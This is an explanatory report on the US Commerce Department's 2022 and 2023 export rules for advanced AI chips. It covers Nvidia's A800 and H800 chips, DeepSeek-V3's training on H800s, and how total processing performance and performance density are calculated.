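# The October 2023 revision of US export rules for advanced AI chips

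## The 2022 chip rule and the October 2023 package that revised it

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in October 2023 it revised the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued both rules. These chips carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train AI models (adjusting a model's internal values by running it over large amounts of data) and then to run the trained models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, which gives US rules much of their force.

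The 2022 rule used two numerical thresholds to define which chips it controlled. Within a year, BIS had concluded that Chinese buyers could get much the same capability from chips just outside that definition, and that some were buying through companies abroad. The 2023 revision changed how BIS measures a chip and required a license for exports to more countries and buyers.

### How a US export licence works

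Most American goods are exported without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. As BIS explains in its *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the starting point is the control list, a catalogue in ten categories that run from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each entry has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A stands for equipment and components, and the last three digits normally indicate why the United States controls the item. The entry also states its reasons for control, and the main one for AI chips is "regional stability".

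For most entries, the exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in the cell means that the exporter needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. A licence exception is a standing permission to export under stated conditions. BIS gives the example of an imaginary item worth $10,000 being shipped to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under one of the item's reasons for control. The item is too valuable for the low-value shipment exception, which has a $5,000 limit, but the entry lists a second exception. If the exporter meets its terms, it can ship the item without applying for a licence.

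If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the licence policy, which sets the presumption officials start from. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must provide enough evidence to overcome it, as officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, for *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024). Case-by-case review lies between the two. BIS decides together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and it has 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President. BIS can also change the policy for a chip without changing the chip's definition. In January 2026 it moved certain AI chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm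 Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups so that a rule can cover many of them at once. Country Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 lists those that raise concerns about missile technology. D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain partners that get easier treatment. A country can appear in several groups, so a rule may cover every country in D:1 except those also in A:5.

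The US also controls chips through the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS and its partner agencies judge contrary to US interests. Exporters need a licence to supply them, even with goods that would not otherwise require one. The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Without it, the controls would miss many chips designed by American companies, because most of those chips are made outside the United States.

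### The two tests of 2022

BIS released the first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022, and the new entry 3A090 took effect two weeks later. In the preamble, BIS justified the rule by arguing that China was using advanced computers to speed up military planning and logistics, to run electronic warfare and signals intelligence, to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens.

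The licence requirement nonetheless covered every buyer in China, from hospitals to weapons laboratories. BIS defended this breadth by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. In the revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it told critics that the policy had made purely civilian transactions much harder to identify. One commenter objected, citing research indicating that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China. BIS granted that this might be true of certain weapons, but answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons do depend on advanced chips. That is a reason to worry about some Chinese buyers, but it justifies a nationwide control only if exporters cannot tell those buyers from the rest.

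The rule also served a wider strategy. In September 2022, according to GAO, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible in key technologies, rather than staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors as before. A fixed performance limit suits that aim well, because the limit on the chips China may buy stays the same as the best chips elsewhere improve.

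A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two tests together:

- Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting traffic in both directions over all its connections.
- The bit length of its operations, multiplied by its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), came to 4800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers reaches the limit exactly, since 8 × 600 = 4800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip could work at several bit lengths, the highest product counted. Exporters used the highest speeds claimed in the maker's manuals and brochures. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, which allows their makers to advertise a higher speed, but the test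 used their speed without skipping. Traffic between a chip and its volatile memory did not count towards the 600 GB/s.

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached the limits for both performance product and interconnect bandwidth. A chip with a performance product of 10,000, more than twice the limit, but an interconnect bandwidth of 500 GB/s fell under 3A991, a much lighter entry that carried only an anti-terrorism control. BIS listed Iran, Syria and North Korea as the countries where that control applied, so such a chip could go to China without a licence unless the particular buyer or use brought in some other rule. BIS seems to have been unsure where to draw the line from the start, since it invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips.

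The same rule restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and of items for supercomputers in China. It also extended the licence requirements for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to a wide range of foreign-made goods.

### What companies objected to

BIS issued the 2022 rule as an interim final rule, a form that lets an agency enforce a rule before the public has finished commenting on it. The original deadline for comments was 12 December 2022, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later extended to 31 January 2023. BIS received 43 comments covering 78 topics and answered them in the text of the revision, published a year after the original rule.

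One commenter thought the rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists in both export law and semiconductors could follow it, and that everyone else would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Another estimated that tens of millions of components, programs and other items would each need analysis or marking. BIS did not agree that only a handful of experts could understand its controls, but it accepted several of the specific criticisms. Commenters had pointed out that the limit of 4800 depended on counting "operations", a word that BIS had not defined and that the industry uses inconsistently. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it with its technical advisory committee. GAO later reported the complaint that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways.

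A second drafting problem concerned products that belong under other entries, such as equipment with encryption. The 2022 rule extended the licence requirement to anything elsewhere on the control list that met or exceeded the performance of a 3A090 chip, and left exporters to work out which products those were. BIS conceded that this departed from its normal practice and could cause confusion. The revision names nine entries and gives each a separate paragraph for such products. Asked how to calculate the rate of data transfer between chips, BIS mistakenly replied that it was retaining this measure in 3A090, although the revised entry no longer contains it.

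Companies also complained that BIS had not consulted them properly and had left them no time to prepare. BIS replied that it had consulted its advisory committees, and that if the 2022 rule had taken effect after six months, buyers in China could have used the time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. This is a strong argument against giving long notice of a finished rule, but a weaker defence of limited consultation beforehand, since BIS officials told GAO that they had begun work on the rule in the spring of 2022. For the revision, BIS allowed 30 days before most provisions took effect.

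A more fundamental objection was that the United States was acting alone. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Others feared that foreign manufacturers would remove American parts and software from their products to escape US jurisdiction. One asked BIS to license civilian sales temporarily wherever non-American substitutes were readily available and allies had not adopted similar controls. BIS wrote that it shared the concern about "an unlevel playing field", but it refused to narrow the foreign direct product rules and promised only to keep them under review. It answered the complaint that the controls would benefit Chinese suppliers by saying that it had targeted "key gateway items" that China does not make for itself. It also refused to renumber 3A090 into the series for unilateral controls, because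 it intended to propose the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

The strength of this objection depends on the product. Companies told GAO that poor coordination with other governments hurt makers of chipmaking equipment more than designers of advanced chips. Equipment makers face rivals in countries with looser rules, whereas many of the leading chip designers are American and subject to the same limits. These designers keep that advantage only while Chinese designers remain behind, so the warning about substitutes was a forecast that BIS could not refute in 2023.

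Among the commenters who were not hostile, one called the 2022 rule the best option for national security. Another expected China to face growing pressure to keep up in AI, and thought it might explore every viable route to do so.

### Why BIS widened the rule

While companies were asking for a simpler and narrower rule, BIS was collecting reasons for a broader one from press and other public reports, the comments and US intelligence. Its main finding was that some chips outside the 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. If so, the definition left out chips it should have covered. A buyer could also match the computing power of a stock of restricted chips by assembling a larger number of smaller ones.

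BIS also cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained such chips. The 2022 licence requirement depended on the chip's destination, so a shipment to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country did not trigger it. BIS was also concerned about resale to China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

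BIS did not name the chips or the companies when it gave these reasons. The Congressional Research Service reported in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that the revision closed a gap for certain Nvidia chips designed for China that fell below the earlier limits. The case for changing the technical limits is therefore easy to check against published specifications. The case about subsidiaries and resale rests on reports that BIS described as credible but did not identify in its explanation. BIS also gave no figures for the trade, so a reader of the rule cannot tell whether the problem involved hundreds of chips or hundreds of thousands.

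### The package of 17 October 2023

BIS released three rules together on 17 October 2023. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". The package had to address China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

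The advanced computing rule dealt mainly with chip purchases. It dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test and kept 4800 as a standalone limit on what it called total processing performance. It also added a measure of performance density, or performance relative to chip area, to cover smaller chips that a buyer might combine. BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for some less powerful chips and high-end gaming cards. An exporter who wants to use it for China must notify BIS first, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence.

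The revision also extended the licence requirement for 3A090 chips, which by 2023 covered China and Macau, to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS put the addition at more than 40 countries in *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing*, a page it began in 2022. Applications for Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, face a presumption of denial. For the other countries BIS adopted a presumption of approval, because it mainly wanted to see who was buying. It withheld that presumption from any buyer headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an embargoed country. Such a buyer now needs a licence for controlled chips anywhere in the world.

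This headquarters test addresses the finding about subsidiaries that buy chips, but it does not cover a Chinese company that rents time on chips someone else owns. A commenter had raised this possibility, and BIS replied that it was concerned too. BIS did not yet restrict remote access, but asked cloud providers and others what a rule on it should require.

The second rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and extended the licence requirements to 21 embargoed countries besides China. It also restated more precisely what help Americans may not give to advanced chip factories in China. The third rule put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Foreign factories that make chips for these companies need a licence to send them the chips.

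The Entity List additions took effect on the day of release. The two longer rules appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 October and took effect on 17 November 2023, apart from a few provisions with their own dates. Some accounts give 16 November, the date in BIS's press release. A law-firm note published in the National Law Review the same day as the release, *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions*, repeated that date before the official text was out. Both rules were again interim final rules. BIS first asked for comments by 18 December, then extended the deadline to 17 January 2024 in a Federal Register notice titled *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. It answered some comments in April 2024 and, according to GAO, was still working through the rest in October 2024.

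The main provisions for AI chips before and after the revision were as follows.

| Provision | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a 3A090 chip | Interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more, and bit length × TOPS of 4800 or more | Total processing performance of 4800 or more, or a lower figure combined with high enough performance density |
| Tiers within 3A090 | One | Two: .a for the most powerful chips, .b for a lower tier |
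| Chips not designed or marketed for data centres | Same test as other chips | Outside 3A090 if total processing performance is below 4800; eligible for NAC if it is 4800 or more |
| Sale to China after advance notice | Not available | Available under NAC for eligible chips, if BIS does not object within 25 days |
| Countries where a 3A090 chip needs a licence | China, later also Macau | Countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless also in A:5 or A:6, and Macau |
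| Licence policy | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial for Macau and group D:5; presumption of approval for most sales to the other countries |
| Chinese-owned buyers outside China | No headquarters test for chip purchases | Licence needed worldwide if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Products under other entries with the same performance | General clause that left exporters to identify them | Nine named entries |

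## Nvidia's A800 and H800, and the end of the interconnect limit

Under the 2022 rule, a chipmaker could keep selling a chip to China if it fell below either the performance limit of 4800 or the bandwidth limit of 600 GB/s. Nvidia lowered the bandwidth. By November 2022, Chinese customers could buy the A800, which computed as fast as Nvidia's A100 but had a third less bandwidth to other chips.

### The same chips with slower links

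Lenovo Press' product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU* lists the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 16 × 312 = 4992, just above the limit. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists identical speeds for the A800. The A100's interconnect bandwidth was 600 GB/s, exactly at the limit, and the A800's was 400 GB/s.

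Nvidia openly told Reuters that the A800 met the US government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed it (Euronews, 2022). One Chinese server maker offered the A800 in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of its newer and much faster H100. The speeds in Nvidia's H100 datasheet (2023) include the gain from skipping zeros, which the export test did not count, so the relevant figures are half as high. By that measure, the H100 plug-in card performs about 1,513 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has a performance product of about 12,100, two and a half times the limit. Lenovo Press lists the same speeds for the H800 card. A side-by-side specification from Integral System, a French supplier, shows that both cards also have 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 2 terabytes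 per second.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 card | H800 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second on 16-bit numbers | 312 trillion | 312 trillion | about 756 trillion | about 756 trillion |
| Bit length × TOPS | 4992 | 4992 | about 12,100 | about 12,100 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Operations per second on 64-bit numbers | 9.7 trillion | 9.7 trillion | 26 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

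Nvidia also made a more powerful H100 for servers that hold eight chips each. It had a performance product of about 15,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese version again had 400 GB/s. The paper comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on these chips.

The wording of the test helps explain why Nvidia stopped at 400 GB/s rather than 599. The test counted traffic over all of a chip's connections, including the one to the host computer. The H800 card's 16-lane PCI Express 5.0 connector carries about 128 GB/s in both directions combined. Adding the 400 GB/s to other chips gives a total of about 528 GB/s.

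The H800's reduced 64-bit speed was unrelated to 3A090, because the chip still far exceeded the 4800 threshold at shorter bit lengths. AI training makes little use of 64-bit numbers, but many physics simulations depend on them. Nvidia probably reduced the speed because of the separate restrictions on supercomputers, which BIS defines partly by their 64-bit speed.

### What slower links cost in training

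Large AI models do not fit on one chip. Developers spread them over many chips, often thousands, which have to exchange data throughout training, according to an Asia Financial report on the China-only chips. How much they exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. If every group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, the groups mainly combine their adjustments to the model at the end of each step. If different chips hold successive layers of the model, each passes its results to the next. The heaviest traffic comes from tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the calculations inside a single layer and have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start.

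Two kinds of link carry this traffic. Chips in the same server are connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link, which Nvidia slowed down for China. Servers are connected to each other by a separate network. In DeepSeek's cluster, according to Zhao and colleagues, NVLink offered 200 GB/s in each direction (400 GB/s in total), and each chip's network card offered 50 GB/s. So even the reduced NVLink was four times as fast as the network, which every large training run also needs. Where the network is the bottleneck, a faster NVLink does not help much.

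Suppose, for illustration, that in each training step a chip calculates for 60 milliseconds and has to send 9 GB to other chips in the same server. An H100 has 900 GB/s of bandwidth, or 450 GB/s in each direction, so the transfer takes 20 milliseconds. An H800 sends at 200 GB/s and takes 45 milliseconds. If each chip finishes calculating before it starts sending, the steps last 80 and 105 milliseconds. The H800 has 56 per cent less bandwidth, but its step is only 31 per cent longer because the calculations take the same time on both chips. Software can hide the delay by sending data while the chip is still calculating.

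The engineers can shorten the step by splitting the data into smaller batches, so that the chip calculates one batch while it sends the results of the previous one. The step then takes as long as whichever is slower, calculating or sending, instead of the sum of the two, and both chips finish in the same 60 milliseconds.

Overlapping the transfer with computation hides the H800's slower link only if the transfer finishes within the 60 milliseconds of computation. The H800 can send 12 GB in that time. If the step requires 18 GB, the transfer takes 40 milliseconds on the H100 and 90 on the H800, so the H100 still finishes the step in 60 milliseconds, while the H800 takes 50% longer. Perfect overlap is also unrealistic, because some calculations cannot begin until the data arrive, and handling the traffic uses part of the chip.

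In a May 2023 Reuters report that The Financial Express published, industry experts said the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 per cent longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. The Chinese technology company Tencent nonetheless expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. The comparison was with Tencent's existing systems, not the H100, but it explains why Chinese buyers wanted the chip. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters, in a report that Data Center Dynamics summarised, that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were all using the H800 by the time of its launch.

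### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is the most detailed public record of what a Chinese company could do with H800s. It describes how DeepSeek trained a language model on 2,048 of them. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of that year.

The training took 2.788 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), used 2.664 million of them and lasted less than two months. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This famous figure covers only the final training. DeepSeek explicitly left out its earlier research and experiments, and a rental price doesn't measure the cost of acquiring a cluster.

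DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, which reduces the calculation needed. Zhao and colleagues put training at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta that uses all its parameters for every token. But the design requires heavy communication between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to reach the right ones. In DeepSeek's training run, communication would have taken about as long as calculation, so the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting if the two had not overlapped.

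The company's main answer was a scheduling method called DualPipe. It pairs two batches, one moving forward through the model and one moving back, so that the chip calculates for one while the other's data are in transit. DeepSeek reported that this could hide the traffic between experts completely. DualPipe requires two copies of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek considered the extra memory small because it had spread the experts over so many chips. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites later work which found that the method works without feeding data in from both ends.

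DeepSeek also changed the model itself to reduce traffic. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread across eight servers, so in the worst case a token would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek halved that maximum by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then distributes it among the chips inside. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

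Communication still occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, leaving fewer for calculation. DeepSeek's programmers wrote special low-level instructions to keep this work from interfering with calculation on the other units. They also tried a more compact number format for the data being sent, but dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100 per cent to the communication time.

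Only part of this follows from the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth, although Zhao and colleagues present much of it as a response to the chip's limitations. They say that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient at that bandwidth. The restriction to four servers relieves the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed down for China, by using NVLink as the faster route. A company with H100s would also have had reason to adopt the same restriction.

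DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence for BIS's finding that chips designed to stay under the 600 GB/s limit offered "nearly comparable" training capability. A capable team trained a competitive model at 400 GB/s, using a design that requires heavy communication between chips. The exact penalty from the slower interconnect remains unknown because DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s.

DeepSeek's success with the H800 is much weaker evidence that export controls in general do not work. The 2022 rule let the H800 go to China without a licence, even though the version DeepSeek used had more than three times the rule's performance threshold. DeepSeek's success therefore cannot show what would have happened without that chip. Controls may even have limited the company. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that it deployed just over two thousand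 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". That phrase could cover Chinese policies as well as American ones, but at least one constraint on the number of chips seems to have mattered more than the speed of the links between them. The low number of operations per token does raise a problem for any hardware limit, including the 4800 threshold that BIS kept, because developers can do more with the same chips as methods improve.

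### Whether to keep a bandwidth test

The best argument for dropping the limit is that it let through so much computing power. A chip with 400 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth could go to China however fast it calculated. The performance product of the chips Nvidia sold there rose from 4992 for the A800 to about 15,800 for the H800, and 3A090 would not have stopped the next generation from going higher. The manufacturer could meet the bandwidth limit without designing a new chip, and the customer could make up for much of the lost bandwidth through software.

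BIS could have kept the bandwidth limit as a separate test, so that high bandwidth alone would bring a chip under control. That would have closed the gap only for chips above 600 GB/s, and it might also have caught networking chips that do little AI calculation. In its answers to comments, BIS said it had never meant 3A090 to cover telecommunications equipment.

Limiting bandwidth still has some merit, because a fixed limit becomes more restrictive as chips improve. Overlap hides a transfer only while the chip has enough calculation to do, and faster chips finish their calculations sooner. If the H800 in the example above calculated twice as fast, it would need 30 milliseconds for its calculations but still 45 for the transfer, so its owner would get only part of the benefit of the faster chip. In a May 2023 statement quoted by Asia Financial, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, similarly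 predicted that the gap between the Chinese versions and the unrestricted chips would grow quickly as training requirements doubled every six to 12 months. The mechanism is real, but his prediction calls for some caution because Nvidia wanted to keep selling the slower chips.

Bandwidth also matters more for running a finished model than the training example suggests. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast DeepSeek-V3 could produce text if communication were the only constraint. Suppose each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and each token visits nine experts. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

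(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6.05 million bytes

At 50 GB/s this takes about 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches and the model has 61 layers, so one token takes 2 × 61 × 121 microseconds, or about 14.8 milliseconds. That allows about 67 tokens per second. At 900 GB/s in one direction, which a newer Nvidia system offers across 72 chips, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. These are theoretical maxima that ignore many practical delays, and the comparison is between a network and a much larger NVLink system, not between an H800 and an H100. But the calculation already accounts for overlap, and the difference is still eighteenfold. This speed is valuable for models that reason at length before answering, and for training methods in which a model generates many of its own examples.

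In the 2023 rule, BIS also considered a different use of bandwidth limits. It asked for comments on exempting groups of chips that could communicate freely with one another but hardly at all with the outside. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips with an external connection of at most 1 GB/s in at least one direction. DeepSeek's network gave each chip 50 times as much. The chips in a group might identify one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, to stop a buyer from joining several groups together. The owner could then train small or medium-sized models but not the largest ones. This is a far more promising use of a bandwidth limit than the one in the 2022 rule, because clever scheduling cannot make up for a connection that slow. However, it depends on hardware that BIS was still asking companies to propose. The government returned to bandwidth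 limits in other forms in 2025 and 2026.

The 2023 rule kept one trace of the old bandwidth test. Under topic 21 of the comments, BIS mistakenly replied that it "retains this parameter". BIS published corrections to the rule in April 2024. The correction to 3A090 deletes a reference to a "Note 4" that BIS had dropped during drafting, but does not address the reply on bandwidth. The reply may also be left over from an earlier draft. It had no practical effect, since exporters have to follow the control list and not the discussion of comments that precedes it.

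### The end of sales to China

In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 October 2023, the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia listed the A800 and H800 among the products that would need a licence, along with the A100, H100, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 (Nvidia, 2023). The requirement also covered complete systems containing these chips. Nvidia expected it to take effect thirty days after publication and, because demand was strong worldwide, did not expect a meaningful effect on its near-term results.

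On 23 October, 25 days before the general effective date of 17 November, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data-centre products with a total processing performance of 4800 or more. Nvidia disclosed this in a second filing the next day. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the products Nvidia named as the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The list does not include the L40 or the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

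Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* (2023) observed that the government usually gives companies a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered. The most likely reason it made an exception here is that Nvidia's customers were about to use those weeks to stockpile chips. According to a Wall Street Journal report of 31 October, described by Fortune (2023), the rules put $5 billion of Chinese orders at risk. The Journal reported that Nvidia had already completed its deliveries for 2023 and had been trying to deliver some of the orders for 2024 before the rules took effect. BIS had warned against this kind of stockpiling when it rejected a longer transition for the 2022 rule.

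Losing the Chinese orders hurt Nvidia less than one might expect from the $5 billion figure, at least at first, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, repeated in the second filing that the company expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, even with the earlier date.

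Meanwhile, Chinese companies had had almost a year to buy A800s and about seven months to buy H800s. It is unclear how many they accumulated. On 15 November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company's stock of Nvidia chips would last for "at least a couple more generations" of its AI model, Hunyuan, according to Fortune (2023). Lau also said that Tencent would have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese suppliers. He had an interest in reassuring investors and gave no number of chips or length of time, but his statement does show that at least one large buyer had bought well ahead of its immediate needs. Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought before the new licence requirement took effect. DeepSeek published its account of training on 2,048 H800s fourteen months after Nvidia became unable to sell the chip to China without a licence.

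## How the new rule measures a chip: the A100, L40S and L4

Nvidia kept its Chinese customers in 2022 and 2023 by slowing the links between chips. After BIS removed link speed from the definition, a data-centre chip's status depended on how fast it can calculate and how much silicon it uses to do so. Anyone with the specifications can work out both numbers, but it is easy to misread a datasheet and get two or four times the right answer.

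### Total processing performance

In the technical notes to 3A090, BIS defines total processing performance (TPP) with a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third: D = A × B + C. An AI model's computation consists largely of these steps. To calculate one output from 1,000 inputs, a model multiplies each input by a stored weight and keeps a running total, which takes about 1,000 multiply-accumulates.

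The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers' datasheets conventionally count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The A100's listed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers are therefore 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. The datasheet figure already includes the doubling, so an exporter who starts from it only needs to multiply 312 by the bit length, 16, to get 4992. Without the doubling, the A100 would score 2496, about half the limit of 4800.

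The rule uses the bit length of the longer number in each multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers by 4-bit numbers counts as a 16-bit chip. The bit length of the running total to which each product is added doesn't matter, even though many chips keep that total at a higher precision to limit rounding errors.

As in 2022, the bit length with the highest product counts. The L40S, a data-centre card that Nvidia introduced in 2023, shows why this matters. Cisco, which sells servers with the card, publishes these speeds:

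| Numbers | Trillions of operations per second | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on the ordinary cores | 91.6 | 2931 |
| 16-bit | 362 | 5793 |
| 8-bit | 733 | 5864 |
| 4-bit | 733 | 2932 |

The L40S has a TPP of 5864. If exporters could choose the precision used to calculate TPP, they could use the 32-bit or 4-bit speed and report half that figure.

BIS also still uses the dense speed, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros. The sparse speed of Nvidia's recent chips is twice as high, but it requires at least two zeros in every group of four numbers, so developers have to prepare a model specially to benefit. A datasheet from Supermicro (2023), a server maker, lists 7,916 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 NVL. That figure is the sparse speed of a pair of chips, so the dense speed of one chip is a quarter of it, 1,979 trillion. Supermicro also advertises the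 L40S with "over 1.5 petaFLOPS" (a petaFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations per second) and explains only in a footnote that this is with sparsity.

If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, export law defines an integrated circuit so broadly that separately packaged chips on one circuit board count together. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the limit by mounting several weaker chips on one board.

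### Why BIS replaced the old count

Commenters raised other problems with the 2022 entry besides the undefined word "operations". One pointed out that a note including "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations" could mean almost any data processing, and asked how to classify a component for a router or network switch. Another asked about programmable chips, which cannot calculate until someone configures them. This commenter suggested that BIS publish a practical manual or borrow measures from other entries on the control list, and a third commenter asked for a formula.

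The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had worked extensively with its technical committees on the parameters of entry 3A090 since the first rule came out, though it didn't record which ideas were theirs. BIS and its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee considered a practitioner's guide, but BIS decided it was better to simplify the entry than to explain a complicated one. It replaced four sub-paragraphs and five technical notes with two paragraphs and four notes.

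The multiply-accumulate is a sensible unit because makers of AI chips already publish speeds in that form, and because shifting or comparing bits no longer adds to a chip's total. The new formula clarified the standard more than it changed it. For the A100 and H100, it gives the same result as the old formula, which multiplied bit length by TOPS.

### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a piece of silicon with circuits on it, and one packaged chip can contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. Newer, non-planar designs raise the channel above the surface, often as a thin fin, which lets manufacturers shrink transistors without losing control of the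 current. According to CSET, manufacturing processes of roughly 16 nanometres and below use non-planar transistors.

In a briefing on 6 November 2023, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Rozman Kendler said that caches, the small memories built into a logic die, count towards the area, while separate stacks of memory in the same package do not. Extra area lowers a chip's density, so if all silicon counted, a manufacturer could lower the density without changing the chip's performance by adding a large, cheap die from an old factory to the package.

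BIS set two alternative tests for each paragraph of 3A090:

- 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of 4800 or more. It also covers one with a TPP of 1600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b covers a chip with a TPP from 2400 to below 4800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92. It also covers one with a TPP of 1600 or more and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92.

For data-centre chips, these tests produce the following regions:

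| | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP below 1600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1600 to below 2400 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2400 to below 4800 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

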